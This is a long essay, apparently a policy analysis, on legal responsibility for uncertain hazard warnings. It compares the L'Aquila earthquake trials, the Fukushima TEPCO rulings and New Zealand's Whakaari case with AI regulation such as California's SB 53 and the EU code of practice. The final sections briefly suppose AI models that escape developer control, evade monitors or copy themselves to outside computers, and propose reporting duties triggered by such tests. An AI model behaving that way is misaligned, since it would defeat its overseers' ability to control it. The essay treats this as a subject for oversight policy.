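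Guido Bertolaso, head of the national Civil Protection Department, called a meeting in L'Aquila for the next day with experts from the Major Risks Commission, which advises the government on disasters. The department said in a press note that the aim was to give residents all the available information. But in a wiretapped phone call, according to the Italian news site Blitz Quotidiano, Bertolaso told a regional official that he wanted to "silence any imbecile" and calm people's worries, and called the meeting a media operation. A court later acquitted him in a separate trial, according to Zazoom's *Terremoto L'Aquila lo sfogo di Bertolaso L'ho salvata grazie alle scuole* (2026).

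Shortly before the meeting, Bertolaso's deputy for technical operations, Bernardo De Bernardinis, told a local news outlet that the shocks were normal for the area and that there was no danger. He added that the scientific community kept telling him the situation was favourable because the shocks were continuously discharging energy. Local television broadcast the interview and national media picked it up. According to Crispi, De Bernardinis did not correct his statements at the press conference after the meeting.

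Many scientists reject the idea that small shocks make a large one less likely by using up its energy. Small shocks release far too little energy for that. Energy rises about 32-fold with each unit of magnitude, so a magnitude 6.3 earthquake releases roughly 2,000 times as much as one of magnitude 4.1. L'Aquila had felt a few hundred shocks, nearly all weaker than magnitude 4.1.

The other statements that prosecutors later attributed to the experts were more guarded. In them, the experts said that strong earthquakes in the region had very long return periods, so one like the 1703 earthquake was improbable in the short term, though nobody could rule it out. They also said there was no reason to treat a series of small shocks as a precursor of a large one.

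These were reasonable answers to the question of whether an earthquake was coming, but residents needed to know how far the danger had risen. A long return period gives little guidance for the week after a magnitude 4.1 shock, because such a shock raises the chance of a larger one. The experts could have said that a large earthquake was much more likely than usual but still very unlikely.

Two more shocks, both of which Crispi puts at about magnitude 4, struck at 10:48 p.m. on 5 April and 12:39 a.m. on 6 April. Families in L'Aquila customarily went outdoors after a strong shock in case a worse one followed, but that night many stayed inside. At 3:32 a.m. a magnitude 6.3 earthquake killed 309 people, injured 1,600 and left about 80,000 homeless.

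### The charge

Prosecutors accused seven people who had attended the meeting of negligently causing 37 of the deaths and five injuries, according to the indictment at the start of the trial court's written reasons (Tribunale di L'Aquila, *Motivazione*). The accused were De Bernardinis and six people in senior scientific or engineering posts: Franco Barberi, Enzo Boschi, Giulio Selvaggi, Gian Michele Calvi, Claudio Eva and Mauro Dolce, who also ran the Civil Protection Department's seismic risk office.

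The prosecutors called the experts' risk assessment "approximate, generic and ineffective". They said that the experts had given the authorities and residents incomplete, imprecise and contradictory information, and that the victims had stayed indoors solely because of this conduct.

None of this required anyone to predict an earthquake. De Marchi (2013), in *La sentenza di L'Aquila riaccende il dibattito*, points out that the trial judge repeated this endlessly in his reasons, and compares the scientific community's campaign for the accused to a trade union defending its members. But parts of the charge were weak. The prosecutors presented two statements as exact opposites, that earthquakes can't be predicted and that no prediction has a scientific basis, although they mean nearly the same thing. A better criticism would have been that the experts treated being unable to predict an earthquake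 as though it settled how likely one was.

### Three verdicts

| Ruling | Six scientists | De Bernardinis |
|---|---|---|
| Trial court, October 2012 | guilty, six years each | guilty, six years |
| Appeal court, November 2014 | acquitted | guilty over 13 deaths, acquitted over 16; two years, suspended |
| Supreme court, November 2015 | acquittals upheld | conviction upheld |

The trial judge, Marco Billi, convicted the defendants for failing to "discharge their duties under the law", not for failing to predict the earthquake, ScienceAlert reports. In his written reasons, according to Physics World, he blamed them for their "conscious and uncritical" part in Bertolaso's media operation. He also concluded that a proper assessment could have saved lives, Blitz Quotidiano reported. He gave sentences two years longer than the prosecutors had requested.

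According to Science Chronicle (2016), Billi faulted the experts for ignoring a 1995 paper that described a major earthquake at L'Aquila as certain by 2015. The earthquake did come in time, but one success is poor evidence for a claim of certainty, and the Parkfield forecast had failed. Even if the paper was right, it would have been little help in deciding what to do that week. If the earthquake was equally likely at any time from the meeting until the end of 2015, the chance in any one week was only about 1 in 350.

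The three appeal judges called Billi's reasoning "uncertain and fallacious" (Cartlidge 2015, *Why Italian earthquake scientists were exonerated*). The prosecutor, Romolo Como, had expected lower sentences but not a complete acquittal of the scientists, which he said put all the blame on De Bernardinis and civil protection. He appealed to the supreme court, which can review the law but not the facts (Eos). Its five judges cleared the six scientists for good (Cartlidge 2015, *Italy's supreme court clears L'Aquila earthquake scientists for good*).

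### Whose words kept people indoors?

To convict anyone, the judges had to find that words had caused deaths in a collapsing building. Italian lawyers call this psychic causation, in which someone speaks, a listener changes her mind as a result, and she is harmed by acting on it. According to Crispi, the courts asked whether each victim found the message reassuring, whether it decided them to stay inside, and whether they would otherwise have gone out and still been outdoors when the earthquake struck at 3:32, nearly three hours after the previous shock.

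All three answers had to be yes, which makes the proof harder than it looks. A judge who is 95% sure that each answer is yes and treats the answers as independent should be only 86% sure that all three are.

The prosecution tried to supply a scientific law through an anthropologist, who testified that people act on shared pictures of the world shaped by authoritative institutions. Billi accepted this as a law that explained the victims' behaviour. Critics objected that the witness had developed the explanation from the testimony of the victims' relatives and friends, and that the court then used the same testimony to rule out other explanations. Seismologists would recognise this mistake from Parkfield. *Terremoto dell'Aquila e responsabilità penale* (Galluccio, 2014), a law journal article, analyses the case's problems of causation and fault.

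The appeal judges rejected the supposed law, noting that nobody had tested it properly and that it had no known error rate. They relied instead on a rule of ordinary experience, that people tend to trust what public authorities tell them with the backing of science. They then looked for evidence that each victim had regularly gone outdoors after earlier shocks, had heard De Bernardinis's words, and had changed that habit because of them. They found enough evidence for 13 deaths, and the supreme court approved the method.

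The defence argued that the victims' own free choice broke the chain of causation. Billi answered that the choice was not really free because the information was false. Crispi, following Galluccio, thinks this confuses causation with fault. Accurate information can also cause someone to stay at home, and causation depends on whether she believed the information and acted on it. This answers the defence better than Billi did, because a person can choose freely and still choose because of what an official told her.

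The appeal court's method is more careful than the trial court's, but the evidence is still fragile. Relatives began to testify in October 2011, two and a half years after the earthquake, when everyone knew about De Bernardinis's interview. Some may sincerely have remembered it as more important than it had been. Giacomo Cavallo, a critic of the trial verdict, goes further in *Qualche considerazione sulla sentenza di Appello* (2016). He argues that a causal link that relies on any probability below one should never be enough to convict. That standard would make almost every conviction impossible, since no witness is infallible.

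### Who answers for a public statement?

Billi treated the seven as a group, so each shared the blame for the whole message. According to *Appeals court overturns manslaughter convictions of six*, the defence lawyers replied that only De Bernardinis had publicly claimed that the shocks were discharging energy, and that he had done so before the meeting began. Nature's *Italian seismologists cleared of manslaughter* (2014) reports that the lawyers also argued that the scientists' opinions at the meeting had been correct. Selvaggi told the appeal court that the scientists had shown a map with L'Aquila in the colour for the highest hazard, and that he would say the same again.

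The higher courts accepted the distinction between discussing a hazard and announcing it. In its reasons, published in March 2016 and quoted by Cavallo, the supreme court treated the meeting as a private discussion among experts and held that intellectual inquiry must be completely free. The judges wrote that a scientist's social responsibility "begins with the social communication of science".

The court set a much stricter standard for civil protection officials. It reasoned that when an agency tells the public about a feared disaster, it is already doing protective work, because people act on what they hear. The agency's statements must therefore be transparent and scientifically correct, and they must be made in clear and unambiguous language. De Bernardinis had met neither requirement.

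In the L'Aquila case, the court also accepted limits to the size of disaster officials must prepare for. In a 2010 ruling on the 1998 Sarno landslides, it had expected them to assume the most destructive outcome that could occur. In *Colpa informativa e cautele autoprotettive nelle zone ad alto rischio sismico* (Amato, Amato and colleagues, 2017), the lawyer Domenico Notaro welcomes the change but doubts that it goes far enough. He argues that if officials must still take account of unsettled science, they may feel obliged to act on every possibility that nobody can rule out. He also thinks criminal law is badly suited to organisational failures, in which many people each contribute a little.

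Another contributor objects that the ruling requires officials to keep a community anxious enough to protect itself. But De Bernardinis's mistake was to give residents a bad reason to abandon a sensible precaution, and an official can avoid that without alarming anyone.

### The civil cases

The criminal courts also held the state liable in damages, but only for failing to supervise De Bernardinis. Later rulings were less favourable to other families. In 2022, a civil court in L'Aquila found the victims 30% at fault in one case, according to L'Indipendente (2024). In 2024, the city's appeal court refused compensation to the families of seven students who had died. It upheld an earlier finding that the students had been "incautious" to stay indoors and cleared the Prime Minister's office of responsibility, Il Sussidiario's *SENTENZA CHOC TERREMOTO L'AQUILA* reports. The judges found no support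 for the claim that the experts, apart from De Bernardinis, had planned in advance to reassure the public.

The student ruling is compatible with the criminal one if the evidence did not show that these students relied on his interview. It is still hard to defend, because if competent scientists could reasonably call a strong earthquake improbable, it seems unfair to call a student careless for sleeping indoors.

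### Candour or accountability

Italy's national seismology institute, which Boschi had led, warned after the 2012 verdict that scientists would stop speaking in public. In a statement that Blitz Quotidiano published, it asked which scientist would give an opinion knowing that it could end in prison. The fear was reasonable at the time, because a scientist who shares the blame for whatever an official says has good reason to avoid advising officials.

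Supporters of the prosecution thought it would have the opposite effect. The sponsors of a 2015 bill in the Italian Senate wrote that, in their opinion, the first verdict had made institutions more attentive and more conservative about protecting life. That could mean officials were assessing danger more carefully, or that they were issuing more warnings to protect themselves, and a court that punishes false reassurance but not false alarms encourages both.

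The final ruling removes the strongest reason for the scientists' fear, because it protects them while they investigate and disagree. It gives less protection to those who speak in public, so a cautious scientist might leave the talking to officials. That would be the wrong lesson from L'Aquila, where an official attributed a doubtful theory to the scientific community and nobody corrected it prominently before the earthquake. The six scientists had committed no crime, but a clear public statement from any of them might have helped.

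### What a probability would have meant

Suppose the experts had given a number instead. In an invented example, a city has a destructive earthquake about once in 500 years, so the chance in an ordinary week is about 1 in 26,000. If a series of small shocks raises that chance a hundredfold, it becomes about 1 in 260. Officials who evacuated the city after every such series would be wrong about 259 times out of 260.

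If such an earthquake would kill 309 people, as at L'Aquila, evacuating everyone for the week would save an average of 1.2 lives. Housing 80,000 people elsewhere at €500 each would cost €40 million, or about €34 million per life saved. If half the deaths would occur among the 5,000 people in the weakest buildings, moving only them would cost €2.5 million and save an average of 0.6 lives, or about €4 million per life saved. Spending a few hours outdoors after a strong shock costs almost nothing.

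A probability of 1 in 260 could therefore be too low to justify emptying a city but high enough to justify moving some people, or telling everyone to keep leaving their homes after strong shocks. The regional office and De Bernardinis presented the situation to residents as either danger or no danger. Which precautions are worth taking depends on the probability, their cost, and how much people are willing to spend to save a life.

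### Separating the estimate from the decision

After the earthquake, the Italian government asked an international commission led by the seismologist Thomas Jordan how to use short-term forecasts. In its 2011 guidelines, the commission urged authorities to publish them regularly, in quiet times as well as in crises, and to agree beforehand on what to do at each level of probability. Regular publication gives people a baseline for new numbers. Residents who had seen 1 in 26,000 every week would understand that 1 in 260 was unusual. If they saw a forecast only during a crisis, they might take any number as an alarm or dismiss it as tiny.

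Jordan and others later argued for the hazard-risk separation principle, under which scientists estimate the hazard, and sometimes the likely losses, while officials choose the probability at which to act. Officials also have to weigh costs, practicality and public priorities, on which seismologists have no special authority. These roles had become confused at L'Aquila, where an official made a scientific claim about energy and the experts attended a meeting whose organiser already wanted a calming message.

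Separating the scientists' role from the officials' works best with a protocol, a set of rules written before the emergency. Marzocchi and Montanari recommend protocols partly because nobody has time to debate every uncertainty once a crisis begins. A protocol also leaves a record, so if a decision turns out badly, investigators can see what probability the scientists gave, what threshold the officials had chosen and whether they followed it. The L'Aquila courts had to reconstruct much of this from minutes, interviews and a phone tap.

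Marzocchi and Montanari report that officials and scientists often neglect the principle, despite its appeal. Their main example is the tsunami warning system for the Mediterranean and north-east Atlantic, which traditionally uses a table to convert an earthquake's characteristics directly into an alert level. Whoever drew up the table had to accept some balance between false alarms and missed tsunamis, but often no one with political responsibility had explicitly chosen that balance.

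Forecasts that show the uncertainty would make that decision explicit. Suppose models give a median wave height of 0.4 metres at a beach, with a 10% chance of more than 1 metre, and officials evacuate for waves above 1 metre. They would not evacuate if they acted on the median, but they would be at the threshold if they acted on the height with a 10% chance of being exceeded. The forecast is the same in both cases, so officials have to say how cautious they want to be.

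Scientists may also fail to deliver a forecast in time, and politicians may refuse to name an acceptable level of risk, since any threshold above zero means accepting that some people will die without a warning. Italy's 2018 civil protection code adds a further difficulty by asking scientists to contribute knowledge that has reached a recognised level of maturity and consensus. Marzocchi and Montanari suggest that consensus could mean agreement on methods rather than on results, which would at least allow scientists with different estimates to present them together.

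There is little evidence that separation improves decisions. The tsunami example shows that officials can hide a value judgement inside a technical rule, but not that people are safer when officials make that judgement openly. Marzocchi and Montanari also have some personal connection to the subject, since Warner Marzocchi testified at the L'Aquila trial and their task force includes Dolce, one of the acquitted defendants. Their group interviewed 32 people who work in risk communication and found that their terms and skills differed so much that it considers the field to be at a pioneering stage.

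Even when roles are clear, the traffic-light colours officials often use can make two nearly identical probabilities look very different if they fall on opposite sides of a boundary. Listeners also give more weight to an expert who speaks for an institution than to the same person speaking privately, so experts need to say which role they are speaking in.

### Who should announce the danger from AI?

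Separating the roles is harder for AI because much of the relevant expertise is inside the companies that decide whether to release a system. Hubinger, for example, forecasts the danger from AI while working for Anthropic, which decides what to build. An independent panel could publish the estimates, a government could set the threshold for action, and companies could provide the evidence. The threshold would need to be based on something observable, such as a system's ability to evade its monitors, because experts disagree too widely about the probability of extinction for a rule to depend on it.

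Spokespeople could also repeat De Bernardinis's mistake of making a scientific opinion sound more reassuring than it was. An official who quoted Hubinger's view that existing models pose a low risk but left out his forecast of extinction would misrepresent Hubinger. The weekly AIRO dashboard already meets the L'Aquila commission's advice about quiet times, because readers can compare each new figure with earlier ones.

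People in L'Aquila could protect themselves by walking outside, so a false reassurance removed a precaution. Most people have no comparable protection against an AI system that escapes control or helps someone start an epidemic. Warnings about these dangers therefore have to reach the companies and governments that can prevent them, which need to have decided beforehand how they will respond.

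## When does an uncertain estimate create a duty to act or to warn?

At L'Aquila, judges convicted an official for falsely reassuring residents. After the Fukushima nuclear disaster of March 2011, Japanese judges had to decide whether executives at Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which ran the plant, had been obliged to act on an alarming estimate they had received. The estimate had reached the company almost three years before the tsunami.

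### What TEPCO knew

In July 2002, Japan's Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion, a government body, published a long-term evaluation of the Japan Trench, which runs along the country's Pacific coast. Its experts estimated a 20% chance that a tsunami earthquake, one that raises a much larger wave than its shaking would suggest, would occur there within 30 years. They had counted three such earthquakes in 400 years, a rate of 0.0075 a year, which gives a 30-year probability of 1 − e^(−0.0075 × 30), or about 20%.

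That was the chance of an earthquake anywhere along the trench, not of a flood at the plant. For a single stretch about 200 kilometres long, the experts put the chance at 6%. They had no record of a tsunami earthquake off Fukushima, but they included that stretch because the plate boundary had a similar structure from north to south. Cornell made the same kind of judgement about the quiet fault in his example.

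In 2008, a TEPCO subsidiary estimated how high a tsunami could rise at the Fukushima plant. It took a model of an 1896 earthquake that had struck farther north, moved it to the sea off Fukushima and varied its details. The highest wave in the results reached 15.7 metres above sea level. The plant's main buildings stood on ground at 10 metres, and water a metre deep around them could have cut off all the power that cooled the reactors.

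The 15.7-metre figure was a worst case with no probability attached. TEPCO also had a probabilistic analysis from 2004, which the Tokyo High Court describes in a judgment. The analysts used a logic tree that gave equal weight to the view that tsunami earthquakes happen only where they have happened before and the view that they can happen anywhere along the trench. They estimated that a 10-metre wave would reach the plant slightly less than once in 100,000 years. A second analysis raised this to slightly less than once in 10,000 years, but TEPCO received it in late March 2011, after the disaster.

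In June 2008, TEPCO's engineers showed the 15.7-metre result to Sakae Muto, deputy head of the nuclear division. They told him that a wall alone would have to be about 10 metres high to keep out such a wave. In July, Muto decided to have the Japan Society of Civil Engineers study the 2002 evaluation before TEPCO committed to any defences.

### Why the criminal courts acquitted

Public prosecutors declined to charge anyone, but a citizens' panel twice voted to prosecute, according to *News Watch*, a publication of the anti-nuclear group CNIC. Court-appointed lawyers then charged Muto and two other executives with negligently causing 44 deaths, mostly of hospital patients during the evacuation. The trial court acquitted all three in 2019. The Supreme Court of Japan (2025) made the acquittals of Muto and Ichiro Takekuro final in March 2025, after the third defendant, Tsunehisa Katsumata, had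 died.

The prosecution could not show that TEPCO would have finished a seawall or other defences in time, so it had to argue that the executives should have shut the plant down until the defences were ready. The judges reasoned that a more drastic measure requires a stronger warning. In their view, the executives had a duty to stop a plant that supplied much of the region's electricity only if the information showed a "realistic possibility" of a wave above 10 metres.

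The judges found that the 2002 evaluation did not meet this standard. It gave no strong positive evidence that tsunami earthquakes could happen anywhere along the trench. The government body that published it had graded its reliability as rather low, and regulators and local authorities had not fully adopted it in their own planning. Newsday reported that the court had found that a tsunami as large as the one that struck was unforeseeable, but the executives needed to foresee only a wave above 10 metres.

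Justice Koichi Kusano agreed with the acquittals but thought the prosecution had focused on the wrong failure. In his view, TEPCO had a duty to report the 15.7-metre result to the government promptly. It took more than two years and ten months to do so, reporting the result on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami. If TEPCO had reported at once, the government could have ordered it to protect the plant. Each reactor had to stop for inspection at least every 13 months, and Kusano thought that under such an order it could not have restarted until the protection was complete. All the reactors at risk might then have been shut down when the tsunami came. He acknowledged that whether the government would have given the order needed careful examination.

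### The shareholders' case

TEPCO's shareholders sued its former directors on the company's behalf. In July 2022, the Tokyo District Court ordered four of them to pay TEPCO 13.3 trillion yen, then about $97 billion. According to The Asahi Shimbun's *‘Angry’ court ruling blasts former TEPCO execs’ inaction* (2022), the judges found that the 2002 evaluation had "a considerable scientific reliability" because leading researchers had compiled it. They held that nuclear operators must prevent an accident even if the possibility is remote. They did not hold a fifth director liable, because his failure of duty began around July 2010, when it was probably too late to prevent the accident.

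The Tokyo High Court reversed the award in June 2025. Its judges accepted that foreseeing any wave above 10 metres would be enough. But they reasoned that if such a wave could come at any time, directors would have to stop the plant while builders worked on the defences. The directors would need grounds they could defend to everyone affected, including people who cared more about electricity than about the danger. The two Fukushima plants supplied about 23% of the region's demand, and stopping one because of this estimate would have meant stopping both.

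The High Court then examined the evaluation's weaknesses. In a 2004 survey for the logic tree, six seismologists gave an average weight of 0.6 to the view that tsunami earthquakes could happen anywhere along the trench. The judges took this as a sign that the opposing view was also respectable. They also noted that some of the experts who wrote the evaluation had settled doubtful points, such as where a 1611 earthquake began, partly to warn the public, and they counted this against it. A forecaster who rounds a number up to get people's attention should expect that to count against the forecast too.

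In *Focusing on ESG Could Prevent Disasters Like Fukushima*, the law professor Hamabe prefers the District Court's ruling. He argues that the directors had received the warning and looked for other experts whose opinions would justify a delay. He also warns that the reversal may lead directors to believe they will never be held responsible for neglecting precautions. The shareholders appealed to the Supreme Court.

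The High Court was on firm ground about the shutdown. Suppose a wave above 10 metres comes once in 10,000 years, as in the later and more worrying analysis, and always causes 13.3 trillion yen of damage. The expected loss is then 1.3 billion yen a year. By the court's figures for fuel, replacing a billion kilowatt-hours of nuclear power, a small part of the plant's yearly output, would have cost at least 6 billion. (This leaves out the deaths, and the uprooting of whole towns beyond what TEPCO paid for.)

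The ruling is less convincing about cheaper measures. The judges held that watertight doors would not have been enough, because operators at the time relied on keeping water off the site altogether. Yet Japan Atomic Power, which had a plant farther down the coast, finished an embankment and some waterproofing in 2009. The judges replied that the company had not acted out of an expectation that a wave would rise above its site. Even so, it had taken a precaution without settling whether the evaluation was right. By treating a shutdown as the only adequate response, the judges made it easier to excuse doing very little.

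The High Court added that directors of nuclear companies should now face a heavier duty. The judges did not expect science to make tsunami forecasts much more precise, so directors will have to plan for tsunamis whose forecasts experts still dispute.

### Would acting have helped?

Residents also sued the government for not forcing TEPCO to protect the plant. In the Supreme Court of Japan's *Judgments of the Supreme Court* (2022), the majority rejected their claim without deciding whether the 2002 evaluation was credible enough to act on. They reasoned that if the government had ordered protection, TEPCO would probably have built a seawall designed for the estimated 15.7-metre wave, which would have reached the main site from the southeast. The real wave also came over the east side and flooded the ground around the buildings to about 5.5 metres, compared with 2.6 metres in the estimate.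 The majority concluded that the wall would probably have failed to protect the plant.

That reasoning depends on a wall being the only likely defence, and one justice dissented. Awkwardly, it also means that the more a disaster exceeds the official estimate, the easier it is for those who ignored the estimate to escape liability. Lower courts have continued to follow the ruling. Jiji Press' *Osaka Court Orders TEPCO to Pay 90 M. Yen for Nuclear Evacuations* (2026) reports that a court again cleared the government but ordered TEPCO to compensate 103 people. Japanese law makes nuclear operators pay for such damage whether or not they were negligent, so these plaintiffs did not have to prove that anyone should have foreseen the wave.

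### What GNS Science admitted

GNS Science, the state institute that monitors New Zealand's volcanoes, got into trouble over hazard information it had not adequately shared. Whakaari, a volcanic island also known as White Island, erupted in December 2019 while tourists were visiting and killed 22 people. GNS had raised the alert level three weeks earlier, and it assessed the danger to its own staff before sending them to the island.

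GNS pleaded guilty in 2023 to a workplace safety charge, admitting that it had not properly shared and discussed hazard information with the helicopter operators who flew its staff there. A judge fined it NZ$54,000 the following year. GNS did not admit that it had failed to predict the eruption or caused the tourists' deaths. The prosecutor did not have to prove that the failure had hurt anyone, because under New Zealand law exposing people to a risk can be an offence in itself.

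An organisation's duty also depended on its role. A judge convicted the company that owned the island, but the High Court quashed the conviction in 2025 because the company had only granted access and did not control the tours. GNS had a duty to the pilots because it had hired their employers, but it would not have owed the same duty to everyone who might have found its assessments useful.

| Case | Credibility of the estimate | What the accused had to foresee | Causation | Role |
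|---|---|---|---|---|
| TEPCO executives, criminal, 2025 | too weak to require a shutdown | a realistic possibility of a wave above 10 metres | only a shutdown would have worked in time | people who could stop the plant |
| TEPCO directors, District Court, 2022 | considerable | a wave above 10 metres, even if remote | proved against four of the five | directors of a nuclear operator |
| TEPCO directors, High Court, 2025 | too weak to require a shutdown | enough to justify a shutdown to those who would pay for it | not decided | directors of a nuclear operator |
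| Japanese government, 2022 | not decided | not decided | a seawall would probably have failed | regulator |
| GNS Science, 2023 | not in dispute | a risk to the pilots | no proof of harm needed | organisation that hired the operators |

### What the law requires of AI developers

None of these rulings binds an AI developer in California or Brussels. Their value for AI is as analogies, since they show how judges have handled uncertain warnings. The legal duties come from newer rules written for AI:

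| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess | whether the most capable models could pose catastrophic risks | much the same | the probability and severity of systemic risks, in numbers or in words |
| Disclose | a safety framework, and a summary of risk assessments with each new model | much the same, with serious incidents reported within 72 hours | full reports to the EU's AI Office, public summaries where needed |
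| Not misstate | catastrophic risk, or how the company manages it | much the same | under the AI Act, information the Commission requests |
| Status in late 2026 | in force since January 2026 | takes effect in January 2027 | voluntary, but a way to show compliance with binding law |

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve certain dangers, such as a model helping to make weapons or escaping its developer's control. This threshold is much closer to the smaller event in the LEAP survey than to the death of a tenth of humanity. Developers don't have to publish a probability for either event. The main duties fall on developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue, and fines go up to $1 million per violation.

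SB 53 also requires Californian developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. This is the closest the law comes to Kusano's duty to report, because the summaries can reach regulators before a model is on sale. Unlike Kusano's version, however, SB 53 gives the state no power to stop the model.

The EU's rules go further. Developers who sign the code must decide in advance what level of risk they will accept, and must not proceed if a model exceeds it. They must also estimate when they will build models that reach more dangerous levels. A developer that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it meets its obligations under the AI Act, which the Commission has had the power to enforce since August 2026.

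Under SB 53, a developer has a defence if it made its statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable in the circumstances. That protects an honest estimate that turns out to be wrong. But a ban on misleading statements still gives cautious lawyers a reason to avoid numbers, because a vague phrase like "significant risk" is hard to prove false.

### Whose number is it?

Anthropic has not adopted Hubinger's personal forecast of extinction, but readers could easily miss this. The summary of the article by Scribner refers to "Anthropic's warning", although the text attributes the warning to the company's researchers. The article also lists Amodei's estimate of 10% to 25% and Elon Musk's of about 20% beside those of academics, without indicating whether either man was speaking for his company.

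A company's formal risk report usually has a narrower scope. In a 2025 report on sabotage, Anthropic judged the risk from its existing models to be very low but not negligible. That is compatible with Hubinger's 10% estimate, which covers the next decade.

A company selling shares to the American public must tell investors about the material risks in its securities filings, and it can be liable if the description is misleading. It doesn't have to give the probability of each risk. The US Supreme Court held in *Omnicare* (2015) that even a sincere opinion in such a filing can mislead if it omits important facts about its basis. By analogy, a chief executive who says on stage that a danger has a 25% chance of happening, while the company's filing describes it as remote, should expect investors to ask which one the company believes. A court might or might not treat the remark as the company's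 own statement, depending on the circumstances.

A reader can usually tell whether an estimate is the company's own by checking whether it appears in a document for which the company is legally answerable. By that test, none of the probabilities in Scribner's list is institutional. But an institutional estimate isn't necessarily better. A government body backed Japan's official evaluation, and judges still disagreed about whether it was credible. A company could remove much of the confusion by publishing its own estimate for a defined event or stating that it has none.

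### Can such numbers justify costly policy?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not use these probabilities at all, because a government that restricts people's freedom owes them an explanation they could reasonably accept. The government can't explain a probability if the forecaster can't. Their example is a ban on releasing AI models for anyone to download, which would burden many people and companies because of a speculative danger. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to companies using forecasts for their own decisions.

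The High Court applied a very similar standard to TEPCO's directors when it asked for grounds they could defend to the people a shutdown would burden. This is only an analogy, since one case concerns a director's liability and the other a state's authority. Both standards leave out the people who would suffer from the disaster, who also deserve an explanation if nobody acts.

Defenders of forecasting reply that people who avoid numbers are still making an estimate. A government that does nothing has in effect judged the danger too small to justify acting, and words such as "negligible" are harder to challenge than a probability. A stated number also lets opponents ask what evidence would change it. Narayanan and Kapoor make such judgements themselves when they claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. One reader commented on the essay that if forecasts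 are so unreliable, this claim is too.

They argue that the burden of proof should fall on those who want to restrict freedom. That rule is reasonable for ordinary policy but works badly when there may be no evidence until the disaster happens, a difficulty they acknowledge. They recommend policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, such as requiring companies to report dangerous test results. If the danger is large, though, such policies may be too weak.

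The more a policy costs, the more the case for it depends on the probability of disaster. Suppose a disaster would kill a million people and a government values preventing each death at $10 million, for a total loss of $10 trillion. A testing rule that costs $100 million a year is worth having if it cuts the yearly chance of disaster by at least one in 100,000. A pause in AI development that costs $500 billion a year would have to cut that chance by at least five percentage points. People who disagree a hundredfold about the danger could still agree on the testing rule, but a government would need a defensible forecast to justify the pause.

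The same calculation can be abused. If the disaster would kill 800 million people, the pause is worthwhile even if it cuts the yearly chance by only about one in 16,000. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that with stakes this high, almost any forecast seems to justify drastic measures. They are right that nobody can tell one in 16,000 from one in a million with present evidence, so the result depends almost entirely on a guess. Another reader of their essay added that policymakers need to know how much a policy would change the risk, which a p(doom) doesn't measure.

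Their argument is therefore strong against basing a pause on a 10% estimate alone, and much weaker against using forecasts to decide what to test, report or prepare for. It also allows a burdensome policy that is based on something other than the estimate, such as a demonstration that an AI system can evade control.

### When the developer estimates and decides

An AI developer usually fills both roles that the hazard-risk separation principle keeps apart. Under SB 53, the developer chooses the thresholds in its own safety framework, runs the tests and decides whether the model has crossed them. The EU code lets outsiders question those choices, but the developer still makes them first.

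TEPCO was in a similar position in 2008. Muto could receive the estimate, question it and postpone the response without needing approval from outside the company. Asking engineers to check a disputed estimate was not unreasonable, but no rule specified what TEPCO had to do while it waited, so the existing defences stayed as they were until the tsunami.

Regulators could prevent this by attaching different duties to different levels of evidence. In a hypothetical scheme, a developer whose tests first showed that a model could copy itself to outside computers would have to report the result within 15 days, even if its staff doubted it. If an outside tester repeated the result, the developer would have to limit the model's access until a review was complete. The limits would stay in place if the reviewers missed their deadline. If the model also evaded the developer's monitors, only the regulator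 could permit its release.

Such a scheme would leave the testing partly with the developer, which knows its systems best, but stop it from choosing the threshold after seeing the result. The developer would still have an incentive to avoid tests that might produce alarming results. TEPCO had a 15.7-metre estimate to report only because its engineers had commissioned one. The regulator would therefore have to specify which tests to run, let outsiders run some of them, and punish a developer more severely for concealing a result than for reporting an alarming one.
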